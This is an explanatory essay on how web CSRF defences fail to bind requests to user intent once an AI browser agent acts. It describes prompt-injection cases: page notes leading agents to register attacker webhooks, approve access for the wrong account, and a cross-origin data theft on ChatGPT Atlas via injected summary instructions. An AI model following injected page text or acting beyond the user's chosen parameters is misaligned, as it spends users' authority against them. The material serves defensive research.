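# Binding authenticated web actions to user intent when an AI agent drives the browser

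## How a website comes to treat a request as the user's wish

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user. Some agents drive an ordinary browser through a software framework. Others are built into a browser or added as an extension, and a browser with such an agent is called an agentic browser. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Google's Gemini (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). The user types a task in plain language, and the agent works through it on whatever sites the task leads to, often ones where the user is already signed in.

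A website cannot observe what its user wants, so it infers that the user wants an action when the request carries that user's login and comes from the site's own page. This inference was usually sound when people did the clicking. It is weaker when an agent clicks, because text on a page can steer the agent, and the site may be unable to distinguish the resulting request from one the user wanted. Intent binding is any mechanism that lets an action complete only if it matches what the user asked for.

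Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an £84.20 electricity bill to a named supplier, and a page the agent reads gives a different payee. The bank receives a payment request from the user's signed-in browser, but nothing in the login shows which payee the user chose.

### What a session cookie proves

HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, has almost no built-in way to connect one request to another, so without cookies a server would normally treat each request as if it came from a stranger. After the user types a password, the server generates a random string, stores it with the user's account, and sends it to the browser as a cookie. The browser then includes the string in its later requests to that server. Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) give the example SID=31d4d96e407aad42 in *Cookies*, a draft of the internet standard on the subject. Bingler, West and Wilander (2026) explain in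 a parallel draft, also titled *Cookies*, that the string has no meaning in itself and the server uses it as a key to look up what it has stored about the session.

A valid session cookie is therefore good evidence that the request comes from a browser in which this user has signed in. The sign-in may be days old, since both drafts suggest two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a session identifier. The cookie is no evidence of what triggered the request, because a person's click, a script and an agent can all lead the browser to attach the same string. A server can restrict this somewhat with settings that the next section covers.

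Ambient authority is permission that attaches to a request automatically, no matter who caused the request. Van Kesteren and Hofmann trace its problems to the separation of designation from authorization. The web address designates the thing to act on, the cookie authorizes the action, and different parties can supply the address and the cookie. Van Kesteren and Hofmann suggest that some sites put a secret in the address, so that anyone who names the resource must also know the secret, but they add that this does not solve every problem.

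### Origins, sites and the same-origin policy

A browser may have pages from a bank, a newspaper and a fraudster open at the same time, and it uses their origins to keep them apart. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port. For example, a page fetched from www.example.com over HTTPS through port 443 has the origin (https, www.example.com, 443). A page that differs in any of the three has a different origin, even if the same company runs both.

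A site is a wider unit, made up of a registrable domain and all its subdomains. The registrable domain is a public suffix, such as com or co.uk, plus the one label to its left, so the page above belongs to the site example.com. Some definitions, including the one in web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, also count the scheme, which makes the site example.com over HTTPS. The wider scope of a site matters because one site can contain pages that deserve very different amounts of trust. In *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Valsorda (2025) points out that an attacker may find it much easier to plant a script in an old marketing blog than in the same company's admin panel.

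The same-origin policy is the set of browser rules that isolates one origin from another. In an example from WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard, a script on a bank's site tries to inspect a charity's page and the browser raises a security error. As Barth sets out, a page may send information to another origin but generally may not read information from it. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that sending is allowed because following a link sends information, so a ban would leave each origin able to link only to itself.

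Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits the permission to send together with ambient authority. In Valsorda's illustration, an attacker's page contains a form that sends hidden fields for a recipient and an amount to another site's money-sending address. When the browser submits the form, it attaches the victim's cookies for that other site. The attack works without the attacker ever learning the cookies or seeing the response.

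### The compiler and the billing file

The separation of designation from authorization is older than the web. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

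A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy looks for faulty code in the compiler and finds none. A compiler that refused all files in other directories would have been less useful. A rule against writing to SYSX would have been no better, since the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were entitled to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update each time someone added a sensitive file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the extra permission. Hardy blames the fact that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and had no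 way to indicate which one a given write relied on.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and needed them for things other than files. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, and knowing the file's name would not give them access.

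A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another party. In CSRF, the deputy is the browser. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, applies the same analysis to browser agents, where the user's session supplies the authority and the page the agent is reading specifies the object.

The agent's case is harder than the compiler's in at least one respect, because the compiler received a file name in a slot meant for file names, while an agent picks names out of running prose. Much of the time, that is what the user wants. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill probably expects it to find the account number on the invoice. Banning values from pages would break the task, much as a ban on other directories would have broken a useful feature of the compiler.

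### How page text gets into the agent's decisions

A browser agent runs in a loop. Software converts the current page into input for the model, usually text and in some agents a screenshot. The model returns one or more actions, such as navigate, click, type or finish. The software carries these out in the browser, which may load a new page, and the loop repeats. In Hossen's experiments, a run could last up to twelve turns, with at most three actions per turn.

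The user gives the task once, at the start, and almost everything else the model reads comes from web pages. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how agentic browsers keep the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses in an interaction history. What the agent read on one page therefore stays available after it moves to another.

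Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads, such as a web page, that the agent follows as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the task and the page as the same kind of input, and no hard rule inside the model makes it take instructions only from the task. Developers train models to resist such text, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner regard model-level defence as an arms race.

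Injected text does not have to look like an attack. The notes in Hossen's main tests were two sentences long, read like ordinary workflow remarks, and contained no instruction to disregard the task. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs, which covered two models and used direct, visible notes. Another model did not comply in any of ten runs on a different version of the test pages, where the note was less direct and in small print.

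The same-origin policy blocks none of this. Wang and colleagues compare injected text to a script, but the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. A script on the attacker's page runs under the attacker's origin, so the browser can stop it from reading the bank's page. The browser does not run injected text. The agent reads it on one origin and acts on another, with the user's access. Wang and colleagues also observe that the policy targets automated data flows between origins and has never covered a person who copies text from one page to another. An agent that copies an account number from an invoice to a bank fits neither case well, because the copying is automated but the user may have asked for it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in browsers that give the agent access across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt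 injection.

### Three questions about intent

"Did the user intend this?" runs together three questions:

- Did a person make a gesture, such as a click or a key press, on the page that sent the request?
- Did the user ask for this kind of action, say a payment and not a change of password?
- Did the user ask for it with these parameters, meaning this payee and this amount?

Someone who fills in a payment form by hand and presses the button normally answers yes to all three questions in a single act, so websites had little reason to separate them. But the answers can differ. In clickjacking, an attacker's page frames and disguises a genuine page so that the user clicks a button on it without having asked for the action. When an agent drives the browser, the user has asked for the payment, but no person touches the bank's page.

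In Hossen's experiments, an agent can take the kind of action the user asked for but with parameters the user didn't choose. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide, and the guide calls for registering a webhook, an address to which a service will send an account's events. Registering a webhook fits the user's request, but the address comes from the page and belongs to the attacker. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorized because the user never chose where the billing data would go.

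One could object that a user who says "do what the guide says" has delegated that choice too. Hossen accepts that, under the stricter reading, even a legitimate address from the guide fails and the user has to restate the task with the address in it. How much of this people would tolerate is an open question, and surely varies with the stakes. The electricity bill example avoids the problem because it assumes the user states both the payee and the amount. If the user had said only "pay my electricity bill", the payee would have to come from somewhere else, and the question about parameters would have no clear answer.

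An agent may depart from its task even when the task is fully stated. Hossen gave agents a task that authorized an outside application's access to one account, but the page requested access to a different account. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in all five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted it in none of its eight runs and reported the mismatch to the user. These are small numbers from a single set of pages, but they show that an agent can choose the right kind of action and still get the parameters wrong.

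An action is sanctioned if the user's task authorizes its kind and parameters. An action is injected if the agent takes it because of page content rather than the user's request.

### One electricity bill, three requests

Using the bill as a test case, we assume that the bank carries out any payment request that arrives in a valid session with a payee and an amount, without asking for further confirmation.

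A request can be forged without an AI agent. Suppose the user signed in to their bank earlier and now opens a page on an unrelated site. A script on that page submits a hidden form to the bank's payment URL, requesting a transfer of £84.20 to an account the attacker chose, and the browser attaches the user's session cookie.

The user asks the agent to pay £84.20 to a named supplier. The agent opens the bank's own payment page, enters that supplier and amount, and presses the button.

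In the **injected payment**, the user gives the agent the same task, but along the way the agent reads a web page whose text names a different payee. The agent then opens the same payment page at the bank, enters £84.20 and that payee, and presses the same button.

| | Did a person make a gesture on the bank's page? | Did the user ask for a payment? | Did the user ask for this payee and amount? |
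|---|---|---|---|
| Forged request | No | No | No |
| Sanctioned payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Injected payment | No | Yes | No |

If the bank required a human gesture, it would refuse all three requests, including the one its customer wants. If it could tell that the customer had asked for a payment but checked nothing else, it would accept both of the agent's payments. Those payments differ only in the payee field, and the bank has no copy of the task to check the payee against.

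## What CSRF tokens, Origin checks, SameSite cookies and Fetch Metadata prove

A bank that pays whenever a request arrives in a valid session will also pay the forged £84.20 request. Websites use four main defences against such forgeries. A CSRF token is a secret that a server puts in its own forms and checks for when a form is submitted. The Origin and Fetch Metadata headers, which the browser adds to a request, show where the request came from. SameSite is a cookie setting that makes the browser leave the session cookie off some requests from other sites.

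Developers have known about CSRF for more than twenty years. The web developer Simon Willison, in *54 posts tagged "csrf"*, recalls learning of it in May 2005. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008), an early academic analysis, compared existing defences and proposed the Origin header as a better one. It also described login CSRF, in which the attacker's page signs the victim in to the attacker's account, so that whatever the victim then enters ends up there.

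In a 2009 remark quoted by Willison, Roy Fielding, a lead author of the HTTP standard, argued that a service should be able to accept requests directed by any host. If browsers attach stored credentials to requests that the user had no part in, he said, the obvious place to fix this is the browser. Browsers took more than a decade to supply a dependable fix, and in the meantime web frameworks built protection into their forms. This protection worked well enough for CSRF to drop out of the 2017 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web vulnerabilities, after appearing in almost every earlier edition.

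These defences mostly apply to requests that change something. Browsers use the HTTP method GET to fetch a page, while a form that makes a payment normally uses POST. The HTTP standard classes GET and a few other methods as safe, meaning that a server should not change anything in response to them. Most CSRF checks let safe methods through, so these defences would do little to protect a bank that made payments in response to GET requests.

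In the examples below, the bank is at https://bank.example and the attacker's page is at https://attacker.example.

### Tokens

When the bank sends the customer a payment form, it includes a long random value, the CSRF token, in a hidden field. The browser returns the token with the payee and the amount, and the server compares it with a second copy. With synchronized tokens, the server keeps the second copy in its session record. With double-submit tokens, the server sets the second copy as a cookie, so the browser returns both copies and the server does not have to store either.

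The attacker's page can send a form to the bank, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the bank's form, so the attacker does not know what to put in the hidden field. A correct token is therefore evidence that whoever composed the request had access to a value the bank issued. Valsorda points out in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* that this defence depends on keeping the token secret, since anyone who can read a token can forge a request. Willison describes a worm that spread through Twitter this way in 2009. Twitter had failed to filter a web address on users' profiles, which let the worm's script run on Twitter's own pages, read each signed-in visitor's token and use it to copy itself into that visitor's profile. Tokens can also leak through compression. In the BREACH attack, an eavesdropper guesses at a secret and watches how the size of the compressed page changes, so servers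 should mask the token differently each time they send it.

Double-submit tokens are also weak because the server compares two values that both came from the browser, so the check relies on the bank's poor control over its own cookies. Bingler and colleagues explain in their cookie specification that a server at one subdomain can set a cookie for the whole registrable domain, and the browser will then include it in requests to every other subdomain. The receiving server may be unable to distinguish it from a cookie it set itself. In an attack known as cookie tossing, someone who controls blog.bank.example can choose a value, plant it as the token cookie, put the same value in a forged form, and pass the check. A network attacker can do something similar by faking an unencrypted response from the bank's domain. Microsoft's *Prevent Cross-Site Request Forgery (XSRF/CSRF) attacks in ASP.NET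 Core* suggests hosting each application on its own domain, which removes the sibling subdomains.

A bank that can't do that has two remedies:

- It can give the cookie a name that begins with `__Host-`. Browsers accept such a cookie only from a secure origin, only with the settings that apply it to the whole host, and only if it names no wider domain. The blog can no longer set a cookie by that name for the bank.
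- It can bind the token to the session, for example by signing the token together with the user's identity. The blog can still plant a cookie, but the attacker doesn't know a value that would be valid for this user.

A signature without such a binding adds no protection. Valsorda explains that the attacker can sign in with their own account, get a signed pair of values from the server, and put that pair in the victim's browser.

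Tokens can also block people who are using a site normally. Lock writes in *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers* that in ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, only the most recently loaded page holds a valid token, so opening a second tab can break the form in the first. Sites that run on several servers must share the keys that protect the tokens. Developers must also remember to include a token in every form, which Valsorda considers the most serious drawback.

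A CSRF token proves very little about the payment itself, because the bank issues it with the blank form, before the customer has entered a payee. The same token is submitted whether the form sends £84.20 to the electricity supplier or £8,420 to someone else.

### The Origin header

The Origin header takes less work because the browser supplies it. When a page submits a form by POST, the browser adds the page's origin to the request. The forged payment arrives with https://attacker.example in this header, and a genuine one with https://bank.example. The server refuses a state-changing request if the header differs from its own origin.

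A match shows that the request came from a page on the bank's origin, provided that an ordinary browser sent it. An attacker could write a program that puts any value in the header, but that program would not have the victim's cookies. Servers can usually accept requests with no Origin header for the same reason. Current browsers send the header with every POST, so its absence suggests that the request came from a program with its own credentials, such as a script that calls the bank's API.

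Valsorda lists several cases in which the comparison goes wrong. The hardest part is determining the application's own origin. A developer can configure it by hand, but that is awkward for software that many people install at different addresses. The usual substitute is the Host header, in which the browser names the server it is contacting. But many sites sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests from the internet and passes them on, and the proxy may change the Host header. The header also omits the scheme, so a server that relies on it can't tell whether a request came from https://bank.example or from a network attacker's fake page at http://bank.example.

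The browser sends the word null in place of an origin after some redirects between origins, and for pages set to hide where their requests come from. An attacker can use that setting on their own page, so a server has to treat null as a foreign origin. If a bank uses the same setting on its payment page, its customers' genuine payments also carry null and the server rejects them.

Some privacy extensions strip the header, which is worse. A forged request then looks like it came from a program rather than a browser, and a server that accepts requests without the header will let it through. Valsorda considers this a security hole in the extension. Some browsers from before about 2020 create the same gap because they did not send the header with POST requests.

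### SameSite cookies

With tokens and the Origin header, the server receives the forged request with the session cookie attached and has to recognize the forgery. SameSite instead makes the browser leave the cookie off, so the bank treats the payment request as coming from someone who has not signed in.

The server chooses one of three values when it sets a cookie:

- **Strict**: the browser sends the cookie only with same-site requests.
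- **Lax**: the browser also sends it when a link or similar on another site takes the whole tab to the cookie's site, as long as the method is safe.
- **None**: the browser sends it with cross-site requests too.

The forged payment is a cross-site POST, so setting SameSite to either Strict or Lax stops it. A request counts as same-site if the page in the address bar belongs to the same site as the target. If the request comes from a page inside a frame, every page around that frame must belong to the site too, which makes clickjacking harder. A request with no originating page, such as when the user types an address, also counts as same-site.

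Strict cookies can confuse users by blocking pages they are allowed to see. In an example from Bingler and colleagues, a user reading email on one site clicks a link to a private project on another. The browser withholds the Strict cookie, so the project site treats the user as logged out and shows an error page. Reloading doesn't help, because browsers treat a reload like the navigation that first opened the page. Otherwise, an attacker could use a link to break a page and rely on the frustrated user to reload it with the cookies attached. Bingler and colleagues suggest that sites use two cookies, a Lax one that lets the user view things and a Strict one that the server requires before it changes anything.

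Lax avoids the confusion but protects less. Attackers can still open new windows or trigger whole-tab navigations to make requests that count as same-site, and Bingler and colleagues call this extra step only a "speedbump". They regard even Strict as one layer of defence and strongly encourage developers to keep using tokens as well.

SameSite also works at the level of the site, so a script on blog.bank.example can send a payment request to the bank with the Strict cookie attached. The `__Host-` prefix does not prevent this, because it restricts who can set a cookie, not which pages can trigger requests that carry it. Whether http://blog.bank.example counts as the same site depends on the browser. The specification includes the scheme in its definition, which would exclude that page, and Chrome has followed this definition since 2020. According to Valsorda, Firefox and Safari never adopted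 it for SameSite. In those browsers, a network attacker who can fake any unencrypted page on the bank's domain can get past the defence.

All this assumes that the server sets the SameSite attribute. Chrome planned to treat every cookie without it as Lax from version 80, in early 2020, which might have made setting it unnecessary. Willison expected the change to reduce CSRF exposure dramatically. But in 2021 the security researcher Yan Zhu described a CSRF attack on the dating site OkCupid, and Willison was puzzled that it could work in a modern browser.

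Too many sites depended on the old behaviour, especially for single sign-on, where a user signs in to one site through an account at another. The last step is often a POST from the identity provider back to the site, and the site needs a cookie it set moments earlier to complete the login. If the browser treats that cookie as Lax, it leaves the cookie out and the login fails. Some browsers therefore make an exception that Bingler and colleagues call "Lax-allowing-unsafe". For a short period after a server sets a cookie without the attribute, the browser still sends it with cross-site POST requests that navigate the whole tab. Two minutes seems to be a reasonable limit, based on experience with real sites.

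In the electricity bill example, a user who signs in to the bank and opens the attacker's page a minute later may have no protection if the bank never set the SameSite attribute. Bingler and colleagues describe the exception as temporary. Valsorda says that the rollout of Lax by default has mostly failed and that browsers' current defaults are not effective against CSRF.

The cookie specification is nearly final. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves internet standards, approved Bingler and colleagues' draft as a Proposed Standard in December 2025 (*Protocol Action*, 2025), though a copy dated November 2026 is still labeled a draft. Van Kesteren and Hofmann are already working on a successor, last updated in May 2026.

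### Fetch Metadata

Fetch Metadata is a set of four request headers in which the browser describes how a request came about. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025) gives the example of a bank's "Transfer all my money" address, which should never receive a request from an image tag. One of the headers, Sec-Fetch-Dest, would reveal that the browser was trying to load an image. Another, Sec-Fetch-User, concerns user gestures and belongs to a later section. The header that matters most for CSRF is Sec-Fetch-Site, which has four possible values:

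- `same-origin`: the request came from a page with the target's own origin.
- `same-site`: it came from a different origin on the same site.
- `cross-site`: it came from another site.
- `none`: no website caused it. The user typed the address, say, or clicked a bookmark.

With `Sec-Fetch-Site`, the server no longer has to know its own origin, since the browser makes the comparison and sends only the result. The browser compares the origin that started the request with every address the request passes through, including the final target, and reports the most distant relationship. In W3C's example, a request that starts at example.com, passes through example.net, and returns to example.com is still marked `cross-site`. An attacker therefore can't make a cross-site request appear to come from the bank's site by sending it through the bank's own redirects. Scripts can't alter the header either,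 because browsers reserve header names that begin with `Sec-`.

In Fetch Metadata, every browser compares schemes as well as domains when deciding whether a request is `same-site`. The browser therefore labels a request from the fake page at http://bank.example to https://bank.example as `cross-site`. Comparing Origin with Host would miss this request, and so would SameSite in Firefox and Safari.

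The value `none` comes closest to indicating what the user wants. W3C considers it reasonable for servers to trust such requests because they "somehow represent a user's direct intent". It acknowledges that this definition is loose and that the interactions that qualify will differ between browsers. The draft also suggests keeping `none` through redirects so that people can paste shortened links into the address bar. Someone who does this has chosen to open the link but may not know which site it leads to.

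Browsers send Sec-Fetch-Site only to HTTPS addresses and to the user's own machine, so a site that still uses plain HTTP does not benefit. The specification is still a working draft, last published in April 2025, but the major browsers already support the header. Chrome has sent it since version 76, Firefox since version 90 and Safari, the last of the three, since version 16.4 in 2023. When Mozilla announced support in Firefox, it gave the example of a bank that receives an action and has little way to know whether its customer or a malicious page in another tab initiated it. Sec-Fetch-Site lets the bank distinguish the two when they are in different tabs.

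### The forged bill payment in Go 1.25

Valsorda's research led to a new component in the standard library of the programming language Go, called CrossOriginProtection, which shipped with Go 1.25 in August 2025. It combines Fetch Metadata with the Origin header and needs no tokens. The source code published by Go (2025) makes the decision in this order:

1. If the method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS, accept the request.
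2. If Sec-Fetch-Site is `same-origin` or `none`, accept it.
3. If Sec-Fetch-Site has any other value, refuse the request unless the developer has listed its origin as trusted or exempted the address it is going to.
4. If there is no Sec-Fetch-Site header and no Origin header, accept the request.
5. If there is only an Origin header, accept the request if its host matches the Host header. Otherwise refuse it, with the same exceptions as in step 3.

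Suppose the bank uses this component with no exceptions, and a customer opens the attacker's page in a current browser. The hidden form sends a POST request for £84.20, so step 1 does not apply. The browser has labelled the request `cross-site`, so step 2 does not accept it and step 3 refuses it. The server returns a 403 error, and the bank's payment code never runs. When the customer pays the bill by hand on the bank's own page, the browser labels the request `same-origin` and step 2 accepts it.

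Changing the circumstances of the forgery shows how much depends on the browser:

| Where the forged payment comes from | What the browser reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| attacker.example, current browser | Sec-Fetch-Site: `cross-site` | Refused at step 3 |
| A script on blog.bank.example, current browser | Sec-Fetch-Site: `same-site` | Refused at step 3 |
| attacker.example, browser without Sec-Fetch-Site | Origin: https://attacker.example | Refused at step 5 |
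| A fake page at http://bank.example, browser without Sec-Fetch-Site | Origin: http://bank.example | Accepted at step 5 |
| attacker.example, browser with neither header | Nothing | Accepted at step 4 |

A SameSite cookie would not have stopped the request from the blog. Go deliberately accepts the two requests. Its developers comment in the code that anyone who runs such an old browser has already made a clear security trade-off. A site can prevent the request from http://bank.example with HTTP Strict Transport Security, which makes the browser use only HTTPS for that site. The browser that sends neither header is harder to handle because the server can't distinguish it from a non-browser program.

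This leaves a few percent of people exposed. Willison cited 94.18% global support for Sec-Fetch-Site in October 2025. Edwards, in *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, gives 92% for Sec-Fetch-Site and 95% for Origin. Those shares have probably risen since, as people replace old phones.

### From tokens to headers

Several frameworks followed Go within about a year, of which Ruby on Rails is probably the largest. In December 2025, Wojtek (2025) announced in *Rails Luminary, modern approach to CSRF and more* that Rails could now check Sec-Fetch-Site without a token, and that new applications on Rails 8.2 would do so by default. The developers renamed the function that performs the check because it may no longer verify a token.

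In April 2026 Willison made the same change in Datasette, a tool for publishing databases on the web, and removed the hidden token field from all its forms. Nette's *A Quarter Century of CSRF. Now the Browser Finally Handles It* describes a similar change in the PHP framework. Microsoft added a check almost identical to Go's to a preview of .NET 11, but MVC and Razor Pages, two of the most common ways to build pages in ASP.NET Core, still generate and require tokens. Microsoft's documentation presents this as defence in depth. Lock doubts that explanation because Microsoft dropped the tokens from Blazor, a third way to build pages.

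The frameworks differ in how they treat the `same-site` and `none` values of `Sec-Fetch-Site`. Go refuses `same-site` and accepts `none`. According to the Rails documentation, Rails's hybrid mode, meant for sites that need to support older browsers, accepts `same-site` and requires a token for `none`. A forged payment from blog.bank.example would therefore fail on a Go server but succeed on a Rails server in hybrid mode. The frameworks also differ when the header is missing. The new Rails default refuses such requests, which blocks old browsers, while Nette falls back on a special cookie, mainly to support older iPhones and iPads.

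Microsoft's version records whether a request looks foreign, but refuses a foreign-looking request only when the application reads its contents as a form. Lock's reason is that an application that reads JSON, a data format that forms do not normally produce, is not vulnerable to CSRF. The OkCupid attack suggests that this is true only if the server also requires the browser to label the contents as JSON. In that attack, an ordinary form labelled its contents as plain text, and OkCupid's server accepted them as JSON.

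Some sites let any origin read their data. Microsoft's CSRF check ignores this permission because, as a comment in *Internal\DefaultCsrfProtection.cs* explains, letting everyone read a resource is different from letting everyone change it on the user's behalf.

### What a pass leaves open

The four defences establish where a request came from, with varying precision, but none of them records what the user wanted. Go's check reads the method, the address and a few headers, but not the body, which contains the payee and the amount. A CSRF token is sent in the same body, but the server compares it only with the other copy of the token. With SameSite, the browser decides whether to attach the cookie without considering what the form contains. If a customer mistypes the account number on the bank's own page, all four defences let the payment through.

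| Defence | What a pass establishes | What can pass without coming from the bank's own page |
|---|---|---|
| Token bound to the session | The sender had a value that the bank issued for this session | A request from anyone who has obtained the token through a leak |
| Double-submit token without binding or `__Host-` | The form and the cookie contain the same value | A request from an attacker who can set cookies from another subdomain |
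| Origin header compared with Host | The sending page has the bank's host name | A request from a fake HTTP page on that host, or from a browser that omits the header if the server allows that |
| SameSite=Strict session cookie | The request came from the bank's site, or from no website | A request from any other subdomain of the bank |
| SameSite=Lax session cookie | The same, or a whole-tab navigation from another site with a safe method | A request from any other subdomain, or a link on another site if the bank acts on GET |
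| Sec-Fetch-Site: `same-origin` | The sending page and all redirects have the bank's exact origin | Nothing, in a browser that follows the specification |
| Sec-Fetch-Site: `none` | No website caused the request | An address that the user typed, pasted or bookmarked |

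## What these defences report when an agent sends the request

When an agent pays the electricity bill on the bank's own page, all four defences accept the payment, whether the payee came from the user or from a page the agent read. They are designed to check where a request came from, and in both cases it came from the bank's page.

The agent opens the payment page at https://bank.example, and the bank sends the form with a CSRF token in a hidden field. The agent fills in a payee and £84.20 and presses the button. The browser handles this like any other submission from that page:

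- It returns the hidden token with the visible fields, so the token is valid even if the agent never noticed it.
- It puts https://bank.example in the Origin header, because the form is on a page with that origin.
- It attaches the session cookie, even one set to SameSite=Strict, because the page in the address bar belongs to the bank's site.
- It labels the request `Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin`.

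Go's check would accept the request at its second step. The injected payment gives the same four results as the approved one because only the payee differs.

How the agent presses the button makes little difference. Some agents send the browser simulated mouse and keyboard events, and others run a script inside the page, but in both cases the bank's page submits the form. A script in the page could even send the request without the form, since it runs under the bank's origin and can read the token. The 2009 Twitter worm got past tokens in the same way.

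### Typed addresses, links and background requests

To reach the bank's form, an agent can give the browser an address. If the browser treats the address as one the user typed, no page counts as having started the request, so the browser sets `Sec-Fetch-Site` to `none` and sends even Strict cookies. W3C justifies trusting `none` on the grounds that the user directly intended the request, but an agent may have copied the address from a hostile page. The browser labels the request `cross-site` if the agent clicks a link on attacker.example, but `none` if the agent reads the same address there as plain text and types it. W3C defines `none` loosely enough that a browser maker could choose a more cautious label for its agent's requests.

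Typing an address only sends a GET request, so a bank that never makes payments in response to GET requests loses no money at this step. If a bank did, SameSite=Strict cookies would protect it from a link on the attacker's page but not from an agent that typed the link's address.

If the agent instead follows a link from another site and the bank uses only a Strict cookie, the agent lands on a signed-out page and may give up. But if it clicks another link on that page, the request starts from the bank's own site and the browser attaches the cookie. The signed-out page slows down a payment the user approved as much as an injected one.

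Some agents also have a tool that fetches pages without showing them in a tab. If the tool uses a separate, empty cookie store, the bank treats its request as not logged in and doesn't make the payment. The security firm Trail of Bits found that current agentic browsers instead automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, January 2026).

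If such a tool can send POST requests, the older defences would stop only some of them. A bank that requires a token would refuse a payment sent straight to it, because the request has no token. However, the agent could first fetch the form and read the token from the response, which a script on the attacker's page could not do. Go accepts requests that have neither an Origin nor a `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, on the assumption that the sender lacks the victim's cookies. This tool has the cookies, so Go would accept its request if it sent neither header. The new Rails default would refuse that request because it requires `Sec-Fetch-Site`. These outcomes are inferred from the rules, not from reported attacks.

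The classical defences keep their full value when the request itself starts on the attacker's page. Suppose an agent is reading attacker.example and presses a button there that submits a hidden payment form to the bank. The browser reports the attacker's origin, as it would if a person had pressed the button:

| How the payment is sent | CSRF token | Origin header | Strict session cookie | Sec-Fetch-Site |
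|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own form, payee from the user | Valid | https://bank.example | Sent | `same-origin` |
| Bank's own form, payee from injected text | Valid | https://bank.example | Sent | `same-origin` |
| Form on attacker.example | Missing | https://attacker.example | Withheld | `cross-site` |
| Background POST with the user's cookies | Missing, unless the tool read the form first | Depends on the tool | Sent | Depends on the tool |

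SameSite also helps if the attacker's page shows the bank inside a frame and tries to get the agent to use it there. A form submitted inside the frame would carry the label `same-origin`, because the framed page has the bank's origin. But SameSite depends on the surrounding page too, so the browser withholds a Strict or Lax cookie and the bank shows no signed-in payment page. The bank can also forbid other sites from framing it.

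### Seven agentic browsers and the same-origin policy

How much of this can happen in real products depends on what their agents can read and do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested these abilities in seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, in which the agent operates the browser.

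Their questions fell into three groups. The first was about what the agent reads, including frames and tabs from other origins, hidden elements, and pages personalized for the signed-in user. The second was about what the agent does, such as following instructions from the user or the page to type into a form. The third was about whether information from one chat appears in another.

Each test page contained a different statement about the animals that someone called Alice likes. For example, an outer page mentioned cats and a page framed inside it mentioned horses. If the agent was asked about the outer page and answered that Alice likes horses, it had read the frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an agent did not do as they asked, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. Their results therefore don't show how often a behaviour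 occurs, and a recorded "no" may reflect either a technical limit or a model that declined.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Follows a typing instruction on the page | Runs its own JavaScript in the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission | No |
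| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The products that could not read frames from other origins could not read same-origin frames either, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Firefox's agent was the most restricted. It received page content only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, which created a visible prompt containing the outer page's text. Edge strictly limited access to frames, but it was the only product whose agent freely read several tabs from different origins.

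All seven agents read pages as the signed-in user saw them. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

The test of instructions on the page was milder than a real injection because the user's prompt told the agent to take any actions the page specified. The page asked the agent to type a word into each of two fields. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini's Auto Browse declined, and at least one explained that it could not follow instructions embedded in web content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to develop a sophisticated injection, so these refusals are weak evidence of how the agents would handle one.

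#### What they demonstrated

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a cross-origin data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visits a page containing a frame from another origin and asks for a summary. Text on the outer page leads the agent to include the framed content and enter the summary into a form, which submits automatically to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame stealing content from the page around it. The reverse attack matters more in practice because an advertisement could steal from the page displaying it. When the attacker controls the outer page, the framed site can block framing, and cookie restrictions usually keep private content out of frames.

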